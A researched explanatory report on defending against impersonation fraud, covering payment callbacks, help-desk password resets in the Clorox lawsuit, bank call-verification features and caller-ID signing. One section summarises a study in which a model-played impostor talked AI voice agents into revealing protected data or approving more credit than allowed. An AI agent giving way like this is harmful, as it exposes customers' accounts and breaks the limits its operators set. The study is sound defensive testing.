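Suppose a factory owes a packaging company $80,000, and an email from the company's usual address gives new bank details. The clerk who pays the bills can't tell from the email whether the company has moved its account or a criminal has taken over its mailbox.

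The clerk's best check is a callback to the number the factory recorded when it took on the supplier. She reads out the new account number and asks the supplier to confirm it. A criminal who controls only the mailbox cannot answer that phone. If an email gives a new telephone number for the supplier, the clerk should ring the old one before replacing it. Otherwise a criminal could change the number by email and then receive the callback about the bank account. A callback cannot expose a dishonest employee at the supplier who answers the phone and confirms his own account number as the company's.

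Callbacks are cheap here because suppliers seldom change banks. As an invented example, suppose the factory has 1,000 suppliers and one in 20 changes its account each year. At 15 minutes a call, the clerk spends about 12 hours a year on 50 calls, which might cost $500. If one false request every ten years would otherwise cost the factory $80,000, the average loss without the check is $8,000 a year. The calls pay for themselves if they stop one in 16 of these frauds. The example shows why a callback makes more sense here than after every key-change notice in a messaging app.

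#### A second approver

Citi's *AI Deepfake* (2026), a guide for the bank's clients, advises companies never to give one person sole authority over a payment. A second approver can stop a payment when the first person has believed an impostor or is stealing the money. A criminal who has taken over the first person's work account also needs the second approver's account to release the money.

A second person's approval helps much less if the approver sees only the invoice that deceived the clerk. Each may assume that the other has checked it, as people did in the passport queues at key-signing parties. The approver needs to know who made the callback, which number they rang and who answered, or should make a call herself. An impostor may also contact both employees, posing as the chief executive. In the New York case that American prosecutors described, the bank's back office made the second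 check and stopped the payment.

#### A waiting period

The factory can also hold the first payment to any changed account for two days. The delay makes it harder for the caller to rush people and gives a colleague who has doubts time to raise them.

Waiting before paying does little unless someone uses the time to check the request. The real packaging company probably won't notice a missing payment until it is overdue, which may be weeks later. The factory should therefore notify the company of the change as soon as it receives the request, using the contact details it already had. An email alone is not enough, because a criminal with access to the company's mailbox can delete it. A letter or a call to a second person there is more likely to reach someone honest.

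A waiting period also delays genuine payments, and some suppliers need the money that day. The factory can reduce this problem by asking suppliers to submit changes to their bank details well before an invoice is due. It should not waive the wait in response to complaints, because they may come from an impostor.

#### Matching the name to the account

Banks in some countries can tell a payer whether a name matches an account number. Large British banks began to offer this check in 2020, and banks in the euro area had to offer it from October 2025. When the clerk enters "Northfield Packaging" with the new account number, the receiving bank compares the name with its record and reports a match, a close match or no match.

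The check can reveal that a criminal has put a stranger's account number on Northfield's invoice, but it cannot show that the factory owes Northfield any money. If a criminal opens an account in the name of a new consultancy, then poses as the chief executive and tells the clerk to pay it, the bank will report a match.

Criminals can also prepare an excuse for a mismatch, such as a claim that Northfield now collects its debts through a finance company. A clerk who has seen abbreviations and trading names cause harmless mismatches may accept this. She should make the same callback whatever the bank reports, and if it reports a mismatch, she should hold the payment until she has called.

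### Do payment controls reduce losses?

Checks agreed in advance probably reduce losses from impersonation, but nobody seems to have published losses for similar organisations with and without them. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) treats out-of-band confirmation, which means confirming a request through a separate channel, as a foundation of defence against deepfakes because an attacker would have to compromise both channels at once. The paper offers a framework and real cases but no trial, and its argument depends on the two channels being independent, which they were not in the Arup fraud.

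A survey that simply compared fraud at companies with and without callbacks could easily mislead. Large companies are more likely to have strict controls, but they also attract more criminals and make bigger payments, so they might report higher losses than small companies even if every control worked. Companies may also tighten their rules after a fraud, so the survey could find more past fraud at companies that use callbacks.

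A group with many subsidiaries could run a better test by introducing callbacks at one subsidiary after another, in random order, and comparing false payments before and after each one joined. It would also have to count attempted frauds, because losses are rare and one large loss could outweigh all the others. Name matching is harder to test this way because criminals can move their accounts to banks that do not yet take part. Losses at participating banks would then fall by more than losses in the country as a whole.

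The case for these controls therefore rests mostly on how they work and on individual frauds that they stopped or could have stopped. That is enough to justify a callback, which takes little effort, but it doesn't help a company much in deciding whether to hold payments for two days or five.

### Why the help desk is a weak point

Weak controls on password resets can undermine the controls on payments, because staff usually approve payments through their work accounts. A criminal who persuades the help desk to reset the approver's password may be able to supply the second approval without deceiving the approver.

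Help desk agents replace lost trust anchors, so they cannot insist that a caller have a working password or phone. They often have to decide over the telephone whether to believe a stranger while other employees wait.

Nearly all the people who call a help desk for a password reset are genuine employees. If an agent handles 2,000 resets a year and one request in 10,000 comes from an impostor, the agent will meet an impostor about once every five years. Agents can be trained in what to look for, but it is hard to stay suspicious through five years of honest calls, and many agents will leave before an impostor calls them. Building the check into the reset software is safer, because the agent then cannot issue a password until the caller has passed.

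### What Clorox alleges

In July 2025 Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the contractor that had run its help desk for more than ten years. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 a criminal rang the help desk posing as an employee and asked for a new password. Clorox says the agent supplied one, along with a password for the company's private network, without checking who was calling.

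The caller then said the employee's multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone) was not working. Clorox says the agent reset that too. In further calls that day, the help desk allegedly repeated the resets and changed the phone number that received the employee's sign-in codes. The criminal used the account to study the network, then obtained resets for a second employee, who worked in IT security and had much wider access.

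In one of the complaint's partial transcripts, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the caller says they have no password and cannot connect, and the agent offers to supply one. Clorox's lawyers stress that the attack involved no elaborate trick. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) quotes their summary of the calls as "no authentication questions asked".

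Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours but still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts its total damages at $380 million, including $49 million for repairs, and has reported receiving $100 million from insurers.

#### The procedure that the agents allegedly ignored

Clorox says that from January 2023 it required agents to send callers to a self-service tool called MyID. If the tool was unavailable, the agent was to ask for the caller's user name and their manager's name. After a reset, the agent was to email the employee and the manager.

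The two questions would have been a weak check even if the agent had asked both. Many people list their employer and job on networking sites, which makes their manager fairly easy to identify, and a user name often resembles an email address. Asking the questions might have stopped this caller, who may not have prepared any answers, but a better-prepared impostor would probably have passed.

The emails were a stronger part of the procedure because they would have alerted people who knew whether the request was genuine. The criminal might have deleted the employee's copy after getting into the account, but did not yet control the manager's mailbox. The manager would still have had to read the email in time.

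#### Cognizant's reply and the state of the case

Cognizant blames Clorox. It told The Record that Clorox had an "inept internal cybersecurity system". Cognizant said Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help desk services, that it had performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

In March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but let most of the suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The companies' 2013 contract limited the damages that Cognizant could owe, except for gross negligence. According to the law firm Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, the judge refused to strike out the $380 million claim and treated resets as critical security work, not minor administration.

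A judge at this stage asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling does not establish what the agents did or whether Cognizant was negligent. Other contractors still have reason to review their reset procedures, since a contractual limit may not protect them from the cost of a badly handled call.

### The British retailers and the calls of 2026

In April 2025 criminals broke into the systems of Marks & Spencer, a British retailer. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose around £300 million in profit. Its chairman told members of parliament that the intruders had got in by impersonating someone, in a deception that involved a third party. At about the same time, criminals attacked the Co-op, a grocery and funeral business, and stole personal data on 6.5 million members. Harrods, the London department store,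 restricted internet access at its sites after an attempted intrusion.

Neither Marks & Spencer nor the Co-op has described the conversations in as much detail as Clorox has. But in response to the attacks, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to review how their help desks authenticate employees before resetting their passwords, especially employees with wide access to company systems.

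Criminals also call employees while posing as the company's own IT staff. In January 2026 Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, described such callers telling employees that they needed to update their sign-in settings. The employees entered their passwords and codes on imitation websites, and the criminals then registered their own devices on the accounts. Stricter checks at the help desk would not have stopped these calls, because they went directly to employees. The employees could have protected themselves by hanging up and ringing the help desk on its usual internal number.

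Nothing in these accounts required voice cloning. A help desk agent at a large company has usually never heard the employee's voice, so an unfamiliar voice raises no suspicion. Cloning matters more when the agent knows the employee or when the company uses software to recognise callers' voices.

### What the US guidelines require

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the authentication rules of NIST, the US standards institute. A private company's help desk doesn't have to follow them, but many companies use them as a model.

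The guidelines forbid services to ask people for the name of their first pet, or similar facts, when they choose a password. They also forbid password hints that a person can read before signing in. The objection to such questions is older than the 2025 edition. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains why the institute had already withdrawn them as a way to sign in:

- The answers are often private but not secret, so relatives and colleagues may know them.
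- People give the same answers to several websites, and a thief who breaks into one can use them on the others.
- Users remember answers inexactly, for example as "Central High" one day and "Central HS" the next. A service that wants to accept both may have to store the answer in readable form, and a thief can then copy it.

Passwords avoid the last problem because a service can store the result of a one-way calculation and require an exact match. All three problems apply to a help desk that keeps employees' answers on file, but they apply less to a manager who asks about something that happened last week, as the Ferrari executive did.

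A service may use biometrics (measurements of a person's body or behaviour) only together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or security key. A match with a recorded voice is therefore not enough to let a caller in, however accurate the software.

NIST encourages people to register at least two separate means of authentication, so that losing one does not lock them out. An employee who normally uses an app might also keep a list of printed codes. For people who have lost every means of authentication, the guidelines allow recovery codes, help from contacts chosen in advance, and a repeat of the original identity check. A single emailed code is not enough to recover an account that normally requires two kinds of proof. The service must also notify the owner when an account has been recovered.

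Clorox's written procedure included the notification but not the stronger proof. Under the guidelines, a manager's name and a user name could not have substituted for two lost authenticators, because neither name is a secret.

### Other ways to let an employee back in

Unlike most websites, an organisation usually knows its employees and can ask them to come to an office, so it can refuse password resets by telephone without locking anyone out permanently. The alternatives cost more, and each can fail in its own way.

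| Way back in | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Spare hardware key | About $30 for a basic key | The employee keeps both keys in one bag and loses the bag |
| Printed recovery code | A few minutes at enrolment | The employee cannot find the code, or somebody else does |
| Manager confirms in person | The manager's time, and a wait if they are away | The manager approves after a phone call instead of a meeting |
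| Visit to an office with identity documents | Travel and lost working time | Staff accept a forged document |

A hardware key is a small device that holds a private key and signs each login attempt. Its signature works only for the genuine website, so it protects employees from imitation pages like those used in the 2026 calls. Two keys for each of 10,000 employees would cost about $600,000. Much of that money is wasted if the help desk will remove the key from an account after a phone call, because an impostor then doesn't need the key.

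People can also lose their recovery codes. IDPro, a professional body for people who manage digital identities, gives the example of the discussion site Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the registered devices and the backup codes loses the account permanently. Reddit can accept this because it may not know who the user is. An employer cannot leave its payroll manager locked out, so it will need another way to restore access, which an impostor can try to use by claiming to have lost the codes.

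A manager who knows the employee can recognise them in person, where software cannot fake a face. The help desk must find the manager in the staff directory, because a caller could name an accomplice. After seeing the employee, the manager should confirm the request from their own work account. If the employee works in another city, a colleague or receptionist there might be able to meet them, since a video call could be deepfaked. Meeting in person should be practical for most office staff, but it does not help someone who joined a fully remote company and has never met a colleague.

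The help desk agent can also call the employee back on the mobile number in the personnel file, provided that the number has not changed recently. The criminal in the Clorox complaint allegedly had the help desk change a phone number during the attack. A SIM swap can defeat a callback even when the number is years old, so for an employee with wide access the help desk should combine the callback with another method.

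All of these methods leave some people unable to work for hours. An organisation can limit the harm by giving them temporary access to a few ordinary tasks, while withholding access to payments, personnel records and security settings until someone has confirmed their identity. The impostor in the Clorox case allegedly needed two accounts to reach privileged systems, so such a restriction might have limited the damage from the first mistake.

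### When an AI agent answers the phone

Some companies now use AI voice agents to deal with customers and employees. These agents do not become less careful out of boredom after 10,000 honest calls, but they have other weaknesses. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested agents in simulations of a bank's call centre, an IT help desk and a delivery company. The agents ran on seven models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese Qwen family.

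A language model, GPT-4o, played the impostor using synthetic speech. It adopted five personalities, including an impatient customer and a confused elderly person, and adapted its replies to what the agent said. Each attempt lasted at most ten exchanges. The researchers counted an attempt to get past the identity check as successful if the agent revealed protected information or carried out a protected action without properly authenticating the caller. They then repeated the test with three human callers.

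| Attempts that got past the identity check | Synthetic speech | Human callers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2 Audio, the least resistant | 18.0% | 22.0% |
| Average of all seven models | 13.5% | 17.7% |

The human callers did better against every model. Li and colleagues attribute this to the callers' skill at improvising when an agent asked for proof. The result is weak evidence that natural voices are more convincing than artificial ones, because the human callers also chose their own words. There were only three of them, so the result may reflect their particular talents. GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared, and a more capable one might persuade agents better than these people did. The agents' models are no longer the newest either, so the percentages are a poor guide to the systems that companies will buy next year.

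The agent's design mattered more than the caller. In the tests above, the agents could read customers' records directly. When Li and colleagues let them only query the database, without seeing the records behind the results, no attempt got past the identity check on any of the seven models. The agents could not reveal the right answers because they could not see them. The researchers made about 50 attempts on each model for each type of attack, so they could have missed an occasional failure. The restriction also would not stop an impostor who already knew the answers, which for the bank and IT agents were facts such as a pet's name or a city of birth.

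Callers who had valid credentials from the start could still persuade the agents to exceed their authority, for example by approving more credit than the rules allowed. Between 3% and 15% of these attempts succeeded, even with restricted access. A company should therefore enforce the agent's limits in the software that carries out the request. Instructing the agent to be careful is weaker, for the same reason that training is weaker than a program that blocks the reset.

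A company could accidentally weaken an agent through the instructions it writes. The researchers told their agents never to refuse help or send callers to another channel for ordinary requests, and a business might well do the same to please its customers. That instruction forbids the agent to end a doubtful call and ring the customer back, as a careful human employee would.

### Exceptions for senior staff

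Criminals imitate chief executives and finance directors because those executives have the authority to hurry people. Xavier recounts a 2019 fraud in which a caller posing as the head of a British energy company's parent firm asked a subordinate for an emergency payment. The subordinate recognised his superior's German accent and sent €220,000. The caller did not need to break a technical control because the subordinate felt he could not question the order.

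An informal exception for senior staff can undermine the rules for everyone else. If payments normally require a callback but the chief executive can skip it when travelling, an impostor can pose as the travelling chief executive. Senior staff also tend to have wider account access. It would make more sense to apply stricter checks to them, and to give them a spare hardware key and a deputy who can approve payments while they are on a plane.

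Citi advises companies to keep their standard controls for urgent payments and to encourage employees to challenge authority. It also recommends agreeing in advance how senior executives will communicate, which gives employees something definite to rely on. If the finance director has promised never to order a payment by WhatsApp, a clerk who refuses such an order is following the director's instructions. Xavier suggests asking anyone who makes an unusual request on a video call to approve a prompt on their own registered phone, which takes a few seconds.

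Encouragement may not be enough for a clerk who fears for her job. Whistleblowing laws generally protect people who report wrongdoing, and a clerk who delays a genuine payment has not reported any. If the company loses a deal because of the delay, her protection will depend mainly on her contract and her employer's written commitments. The employer can promise not to penalise anyone for completing a required check, even when the request was genuine and the delay lost money. It can also record who pressed for an exception, so that executives who do so have to explain why afterwards.

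Employees will judge such a promise by what happens the first time someone relies on it. A chief executive can make it believable by phoning the accounts department with a genuine request, waiting for the callback, and thanking the clerk who made it.

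## How can you tell that your bank or a public agency is really calling?

A bank may tell its staff to challenge every caller and still expect customers to trust its own calls. When a bank rings a customer, the employee typically gives a name that the customer cannot check, then asks for a date of birth or part of a password before discussing the account. The bank asks because somebody else may have answered the phone. The customer has as much reason to doubt the caller, but usually gets no proof. When CommBank (2023), one of Australia's largest banks, launched a caller check in its app, it acknowledged that customers previously had no easy way to verify that they were speaking to the bank.

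Whoever answers security questions first takes the greater risk. Someone pretending to work for the bank can ask a customer the usual questions, write down the answers, and later call the real bank as the customer. An impostor who has both the customer and the bank on the line can relay each question as the bank asks it. Customers are used to these questions from years of honest calls, so they are unlikely to find them suspicious.

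Banks' own advice can be hard to follow. In *Making it clear when we're on a call with you* (2023), the British app-based bank Monzo promises that its staff will always go through security questions when they phone, and that they will never ask for personal information. A customer would struggle to apply both rules at once. Monzo's promise that its staff will never phone without first arranging the call in the app's chat is more useful, because a customer can treat any unexpected call as fake.

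A public agency may phone someone only once in several years, so the two are less likely to have set anything up in advance. The main checks differ in what they prove:

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ringing the number on the bank card | The customer has reached the bank | Malicious software on the phone may divert the call |
| A notice in the bank's app | The bank has a call in progress with someone it takes to be this customer | The impostor may be talking to both sides |
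| Caller ID signed by a phone company | The phone company vouches for the number, if it gave its top grade | The caller may lie about who they are |
| A picture or phrase that the customer chose | The other side knows the secret or can fetch it | Customers may not notice when it is missing |

### The number on the card

The number on a bank card is a good trust anchor because the bank supplied it before the suspicious call. A number from an old letter or an agency's official website also works. To check the call, the customer hangs up without answering any questions and calls one of these numbers.

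The number on the card is much less useful for judging an incoming call. According to Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, a help page for Android users, banks have some numbers that customers can call but banks never call from. An incoming call that shows one of these numbers is certainly fake. A careful customer who sees that the number on the screen matches the one on the card could therefore wrongly conclude that the call is real.

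Callbacks also take time. The customer may wait in a queue, then reach an employee who knows nothing about the first call. Banks could make this easier by noting every outgoing call on the customer's account, so that whoever answers can confirm the bank made it.

### A notice in the bank's app

Monzo's app shows customers whether a Monzo employee is on the phone with them. During a genuine call, it displays the employee's name. Otherwise, as Monzo's screenshots show, it displays "We're not talking to you" and tells the customer to hang up. If the phone has no internet connection, the app advises against answering anyone who claims to be from the bank. Monzo also warns customers not to believe a caller who blames a technical fault or claims to belong to a special team that the app doesn't cover.

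Monzo originally put the notice in a settings menu, where customers had to know to look for it, but later moved it to a banner at the top of the app's home screen. Revolut, another app-based bank, has a similar feature that also detects calls made through other apps. Customers of either bank still have to open the app during the call.

With CommBank's version, the customer has to ask the caller to use CallerCheck, and the bank then sends a notification to the customer's app (*What is CallerCheck?*). This works even if the call came to a landline, as long as the customer has the app on a phone nearby.

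A relay could defeat these notices in principle. One criminal rings the bank posing as the customer, while another rings the customer posing as the bank. The bank then has a real call in progress under the customer's name, so the app may confirm it. For this to work, the first criminal would have to get far enough with the bank for it to link the call to the account. A notice that stated who had rung whom would expose the trick, provided the customer read it carefully. This matters for CallerCheck because CommBank uses it for calls in both directions.

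#### Take-up and results

Monzo received about 700 fraud reports a month through the call notice in its app soon after launch. *Monzo unveils three fraud-fighting tools*, an article by the British consumer organisation Which?, later reported more than 4,000 in part of one year. These reports are better evidence than a survey of intentions because they come from customers who found the notice and used it to report a caller. But some of those customers would have hung up without the notice, and the figures exclude customers who never opened the app.

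CommBank's figures are larger but harder to interpret. CommBank (2023) reported around 420,000 of what appear to be customers using CallerCheck between November 2022 and August 2023. CommBank (2024) reported 3.8 million uses in the year to June 2024. If the first figure counts customers, comparing the two doesn't show how fast use grew. The second may also include many calls in which the bank was checking the customer's identity.

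Scam losses among CommBank's customers halved in the year to June 2024, but the bank introduced or expanded several measures at about the same time. It credits NameCheck, its name-matching service for payments, with preventing more than A$40 million in scam payments. It gives no such figure for CallerCheck, so we can't tell from these numbers how much money the call check saved.

### Caller ID signed by phone companies

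STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards that lets phone companies sign the caller IDs of the calls they carry. It is meant to make spoofing harder, and American regulators require phone companies to use it. The company where a call starts attaches a signature with one of three grades:

- **A:** the company knows its customer and has established that the customer may use the number.
- **B:** the company knows the customer but has not established a right to the number.
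- **C:** the company knows only where the call entered its network.

The company that delivers the call checks the signature. It may then show the recipient a label such as "Verified" or "Scam Likely".

An A grade, even when properly awarded, applies to the number, not the person using it. A fraudster can rent a number legitimately, receive the top grade, and then claim to be from a bank. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* describes an earlier test of a green "Verified Number" label, which helped people decide to trust a call but did not show what the caller wanted. Such a label could make a scam from a rented number more convincing.

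Many calls also arrive unsigned. TransNexus, a company that sells call-signing software, reports in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* that 30.1% of calls arrived with an A, 3.3% with a B and 8.3% with a C, which leaves about 58% with no signature. The figures come from hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus' products, so they may not match the whole country.

According to TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers carried a signature in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers. Many small carriers still use older equipment that cannot pass signatures on. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of fraud, since a genuine caller may just use a small carrier.

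The A grade has also become a less reliable sign that a call is legitimate, partly because smaller carriers sign calls carelessly, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*, a summary from the mobile industry's trade body. In May 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, proposed writing the three grades into its rules and raising the standards for awarding them (*Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, 2026).

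### The missing picture

In the 2000s several banks used pictures to try to prove their identity to customers online. Each customer chose a picture, such as a photograph of a boat, and the bank's website displayed it above the password box. The bank told customers not to type their password unless they saw their picture. An impostor supposedly would not know which picture to show.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues tested whether customers followed that instruction. They recruited 67 customers of one bank, most of them students, and asked them to look up harmless details such as the date of the last statement. Some used their own accounts and others played an invented customer. As participants logged in for successive tasks, the researchers' software made the connection look increasingly dangerous.

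| Sign of danger | All participants who logged in | Those using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Browser's signs of a secure connection missing | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Chosen picture missing | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page browser warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

Participants saw a notice in place of the picture, saying that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" feature. The notice's heading misspelt "maintenance". Almost everyone typed their password anyway, including all 17 people whose instructions had stressed that the character they were playing cared about security.

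The experiment suggests that people notice a wrong signal more readily than an absent one. A customer has to remember that a picture belongs on the page to recognise its absence as a warning sign, but can understand an explicit warning without remembering anything. The impostor can also put an excuse where the picture should be. The comparison is not exact, because all participants saw the signs in the same order and may have been more suspicious by the time the warning appeared. The warning also blocked the page until they clicked through it.

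The picture also didn't prove much when it was there. An impostor's website could collect a customer's username, enter it on the bank's real site, and copy the picture it returned. If the real site asked a security question first, the impostor could relay that too. One participant continued past the browser's warning partly because the right picture then appeared. A secret phrase that a bank employee reads out over the phone would have similar weaknesses, because the customer must notice if the caller leaves it out, and an impostor may be able to get it from the bank.

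### Leaving the noticing to the phone

A phone can check every call for an expected signal and warn the user if it is missing. Liderman (2026), in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026*, announced a Google feature, verified financial calls, that makes this check for banks. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, Android checks with the bank's app. If the app reports that the bank is not calling, the phone ends the call. It also ends any call that displays a number the bank never uses for outgoing calls.

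Google's feature requires Android 11 or later, and the customer must have signed in to the bank's app. Google began with Revolut and two Latin American banks, Itaú and Nubank, and has published no results. The feature works against spoofed bank numbers, but a fraudster who calls from an unfamiliar number and claims to be from the bank's fraud department can still get through. Its big advantage over Monzo's banner is that a frightened customer doesn't have to remember to open anything.

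Google extended the idea to relatives and friends a month later. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes a feature in which a contact's phone sends a silent, encrypted confirmation whenever it places a call. If the confirmation is missing, the recipient's phone checks with the contact's real phone. If that phone replies that it isn't making a call, the recipient is warned to hang up. This could expose a scammer who calls a mother using her daughter's cloned voice and spoofed number, but only if mother and daughter both have suitable Android phones and use Google's calling app. The feature would not help against a caller who claims to have a new number.

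### Marks hidden in the sound of a call

Two research systems put proof of identity into the call's audio. One of them, *CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), is designed for ordinary phone calls with no internet connection. The bank and the customer's phone must first share a secret key, perhaps when the customer opens an account. Software then hides data in each side's speech by changing the sound slightly.

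1. The bank's system hides a start signal in the employee's speech.
2. The customer's phone hides a fresh random number in the customer's speech.
3. The bank's system combines that number with the shared key in a one-way calculation and sends back the result.
4. The customer's phone does the same calculation. If the results match, it sends a final signal to confirm that the caller has the key.

Replaying a recording of an earlier call fails because the random number changes each time. The drawback is that the whole exchange takes about a minute. The speech can carry only 25 bits a second, and error correction lengthens the random number and the reply to 511 bits each, so each takes about 20 seconds to send (511 ÷ 25). An impostor can still get the information he wants if the customer answers questions before the exchange finishes.

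*ULTRASOUND WATERMARK* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead checks that the caller's speech comes with matching mouth movements. The caller's phone plays sounds too high to hear and records their reflections from the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks. It combines these movements with the speech to create a hidden mark, which the recipient's phone looks for. Cloned speech played into the phone has no matching mouth movements.

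| | CallShield | Ultrasound Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What both phones need | The software and a key shared beforehand | The same app |
| Test conditions | Recorded phone conversations sent over a simulated line | Recordings of 22 speakers on eight phone models, plus a small trial with live internet calls |
| Genuine speech or callers accepted | 86% at the first attempt, 99.2% with retries | 93% |
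| Impostors accepted | None without the key | 1% with a fake voice alone, 30–37% with matching mouth movements |
| Time | About 63 seconds to complete | Less than 200 milliseconds of added delay |

These results are for clear audio. CallShield still succeeded at least 95% of the time when the researchers added typical noise, echo or filtering and allowed retries, though they did not test it on live phone networks. Ultrasound Watermark worked well with background noise but badly with some kinds of compression. It recognised only 1% of genuine speech compressed with AAC, a common audio format. With Opus, which many calling apps use, it recognised 97% at a high data rate but 8% at half that rate, so a missing watermark would often mean only that the app had compressed the call.

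The 30–37% figure comes from pairing replayed or synthetic speech with the mouth movements of another person saying the same sentence. A fraudster might also speak live through software that changes his voice. Hao and colleagues argue that the software's delay would make the voice lag behind the mouth movements, but the fastest program they timed took only 36 milliseconds, and faster ones will probably follow.

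A more basic limitation of Ultrasound Watermark for bank calls is that it checks whether a live person is speaking, but not who that person is. A fraudster who says "I'm calling from your bank" in his own voice should pass. The system is more useful to the mother, who knows how her daughter sounds and needs to rule out a clone. CallShield suits banks better because its key links the call to an institution, although it can't detect a dishonest employee who has access to the system.

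### A warning spoken aloud

Most warnings about suspicious calls appear on a screen, which is little use to someone who cannot see it. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* tested spoken warnings on 36 legally blind and 36 sighted Americans. The researchers invited them to an interview about unsolicited communication, then called them the day before the interview with a recorded scam. One version offered a lower interest rate, and the other claimed to be from the Social Security Administration, the American benefits agency. Both told people to press one.

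A third of the participants heard no warning. Another third first heard the warning "This call is likely a scam. Hang up immediately, otherwise, proceed with caution." The rest heard that warning and a reason for it, such as that government agencies never discuss legal matters over the phone.

Only two people pressed one. Both were blind and had heard the longer warning about Social Security. One had trouble with a screen reader, the software that reads a phone's display aloud, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. None of the 24 people who received no warning pressed one, so the experiment cannot show that warnings prevent losses. Many people never heard the message live. Of the 24 people who received the interest-rate call with a warning, ten listened and hung up, while the others declined the call or let it go to voicemail.

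The study is more useful as a guide to design. People in a pilot rejected a version that let them press a key to continue or hang up, because that option might sound like part of the scam. They also wanted the warning to be in a clearly different voice from the caller's. A scammer could still imitate the system by playing a recording that says the phone company has verified the call. Scammers would have no useful message to copy if the system played only warnings and never said that a call was verified.

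Participants also said that when a phone company marks a call "Scam Likely", some screen readers announce the label but not the number. If the label is wrong, a blind person may reject a call from their doctor without learning who rang.

### Customers without a smartphone

Customers without smartphones cannot use the checks in banks' apps. If a customer doesn't have a recent version of CommBank's app, the bank uses its standard identification process, in which the customer has to prove who they are. People without smartphones can only check a call by ringing the number on their card, so banks need to keep that line open and answer it quickly.

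On some networks, a landline call stays connected for a short time if only the person who received it hangs up. A fraudster can stay on the line, play a dialling tone and pretend to be the bank when the customer tries to ring it. The customer can avoid this by using another phone, or by ringing a friend first to make sure the line is clear.

Banks and agencies could also prove their identity by post. Before phoning someone, a pensions office could send a letter with a reference number and a date for the call. The caller would have to read out the number before asking anything. The letter would include an instruction, in large print, to hang up on anyone who asked for the number instead. A thief who opened the letter could still make the call, and the recipient would have to remember to wait for the number. But the recipient could keep the letter beside the telephone, and would need no app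 and have much less to remember than with a picture chosen years before.

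## Can verification through relationships scale?

A mother and daughter can agree on a code word in a few minutes, but the same method may not suit a company or a country. It can come under strain if more people take part, each person has more contacts to check, or impostors make more attempts each day.

### More people

If every pair of people has its own secret, *n* people need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 secrets. A family of five needs 10, and a firm of 1,000 needs 499,500. Hellman (1978) used the same arithmetic in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* to explain why separate keys would be too expensive for a commercial network. A million subscribers would need almost 500 billion keys.

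A single secret for the whole group takes much less work, but each new member makes a leak more likely. If each of *n* members independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret in a year, the chance that it leaks that year is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

| People | Separate secrets for every pair | Secrets each person keeps | Yearly chance that one common secret leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 5% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 63% |
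| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 | more than 99.9% |

If one person leaks a shared secret, everyone who relies on it is also exposed, whereas someone who is careless with separate secrets exposes only their own. A family of five can choose a new word at their next lunch, but a firm of 1,000 would have to change its word all the time.

A central directory needs only one enrolment per person. Hellman describes a version in which each user shares one key with a distribution centre, which supplies a new key for each conversation. The firm would need 1,000 enrolments instead of 499,500 secrets, but everyone would depend on the centre being honest and secure. With public keys, the centre need not hold anyone's secrets, but whoever runs the directory can still list a false key, which is why Signal and WhatsApp added key transparency.

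Insiders are part of this risk. Suppose 20 administrators can change entries in the firm's directory, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of taking a bribe or falling for a trick. The chance that at least one does is about 9.5% a year, and that person could replace anybody's phone number or key. Requiring a second administrator to approve each change reduces this risk, as it does with payments.

### More contacts

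The figure of 499,500 overstates the firm's problem, because most pairs of employees will never ask each other for anything worth stealing. If only ten employees can release payments, 9,945 pairs include at least one of them, or about 2% of the total. Similarly, the mother may have 150 names in her phone, but she would probably send money the same day to only four or five of them.

Upkeep also grows with the number of contacts. If each person gets a new phone every three years, 150 contacts produce about one change a week, which is too many to confirm by calling, while five close relatives produce fewer than two a year. Manual checks are therefore practical for a handful of people, and the rest need another method.

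### More attacks

In a February 2026 AP-NORC poll of 1,133 American adults, 58% said that every day they received messages, calls or advertisements they suspected were scams (*Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, 2026). The most common kinds concerned parcels, banks, loans and credit cards, and most did not involve someone posing as a relative. But among people who had encountered scam attempts, 21% of those aged 60 or over had encountered someone posing as a friend or relative, compared with 6% of those under 30.

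A small error rate matters much more when attempts are frequent. Suppose someone forgets to check a convincing impostor one time in 1,000. Their chance of making a mistake within a year is 0.1% if they face one such attempt that year, and about 31% if they face one every day.

Attempts used to be rarer partly because targeting individuals took work. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which might get an attacker into an occasional bank account. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would have cost far more than the names were worth, so most people were safe with a weak secret.

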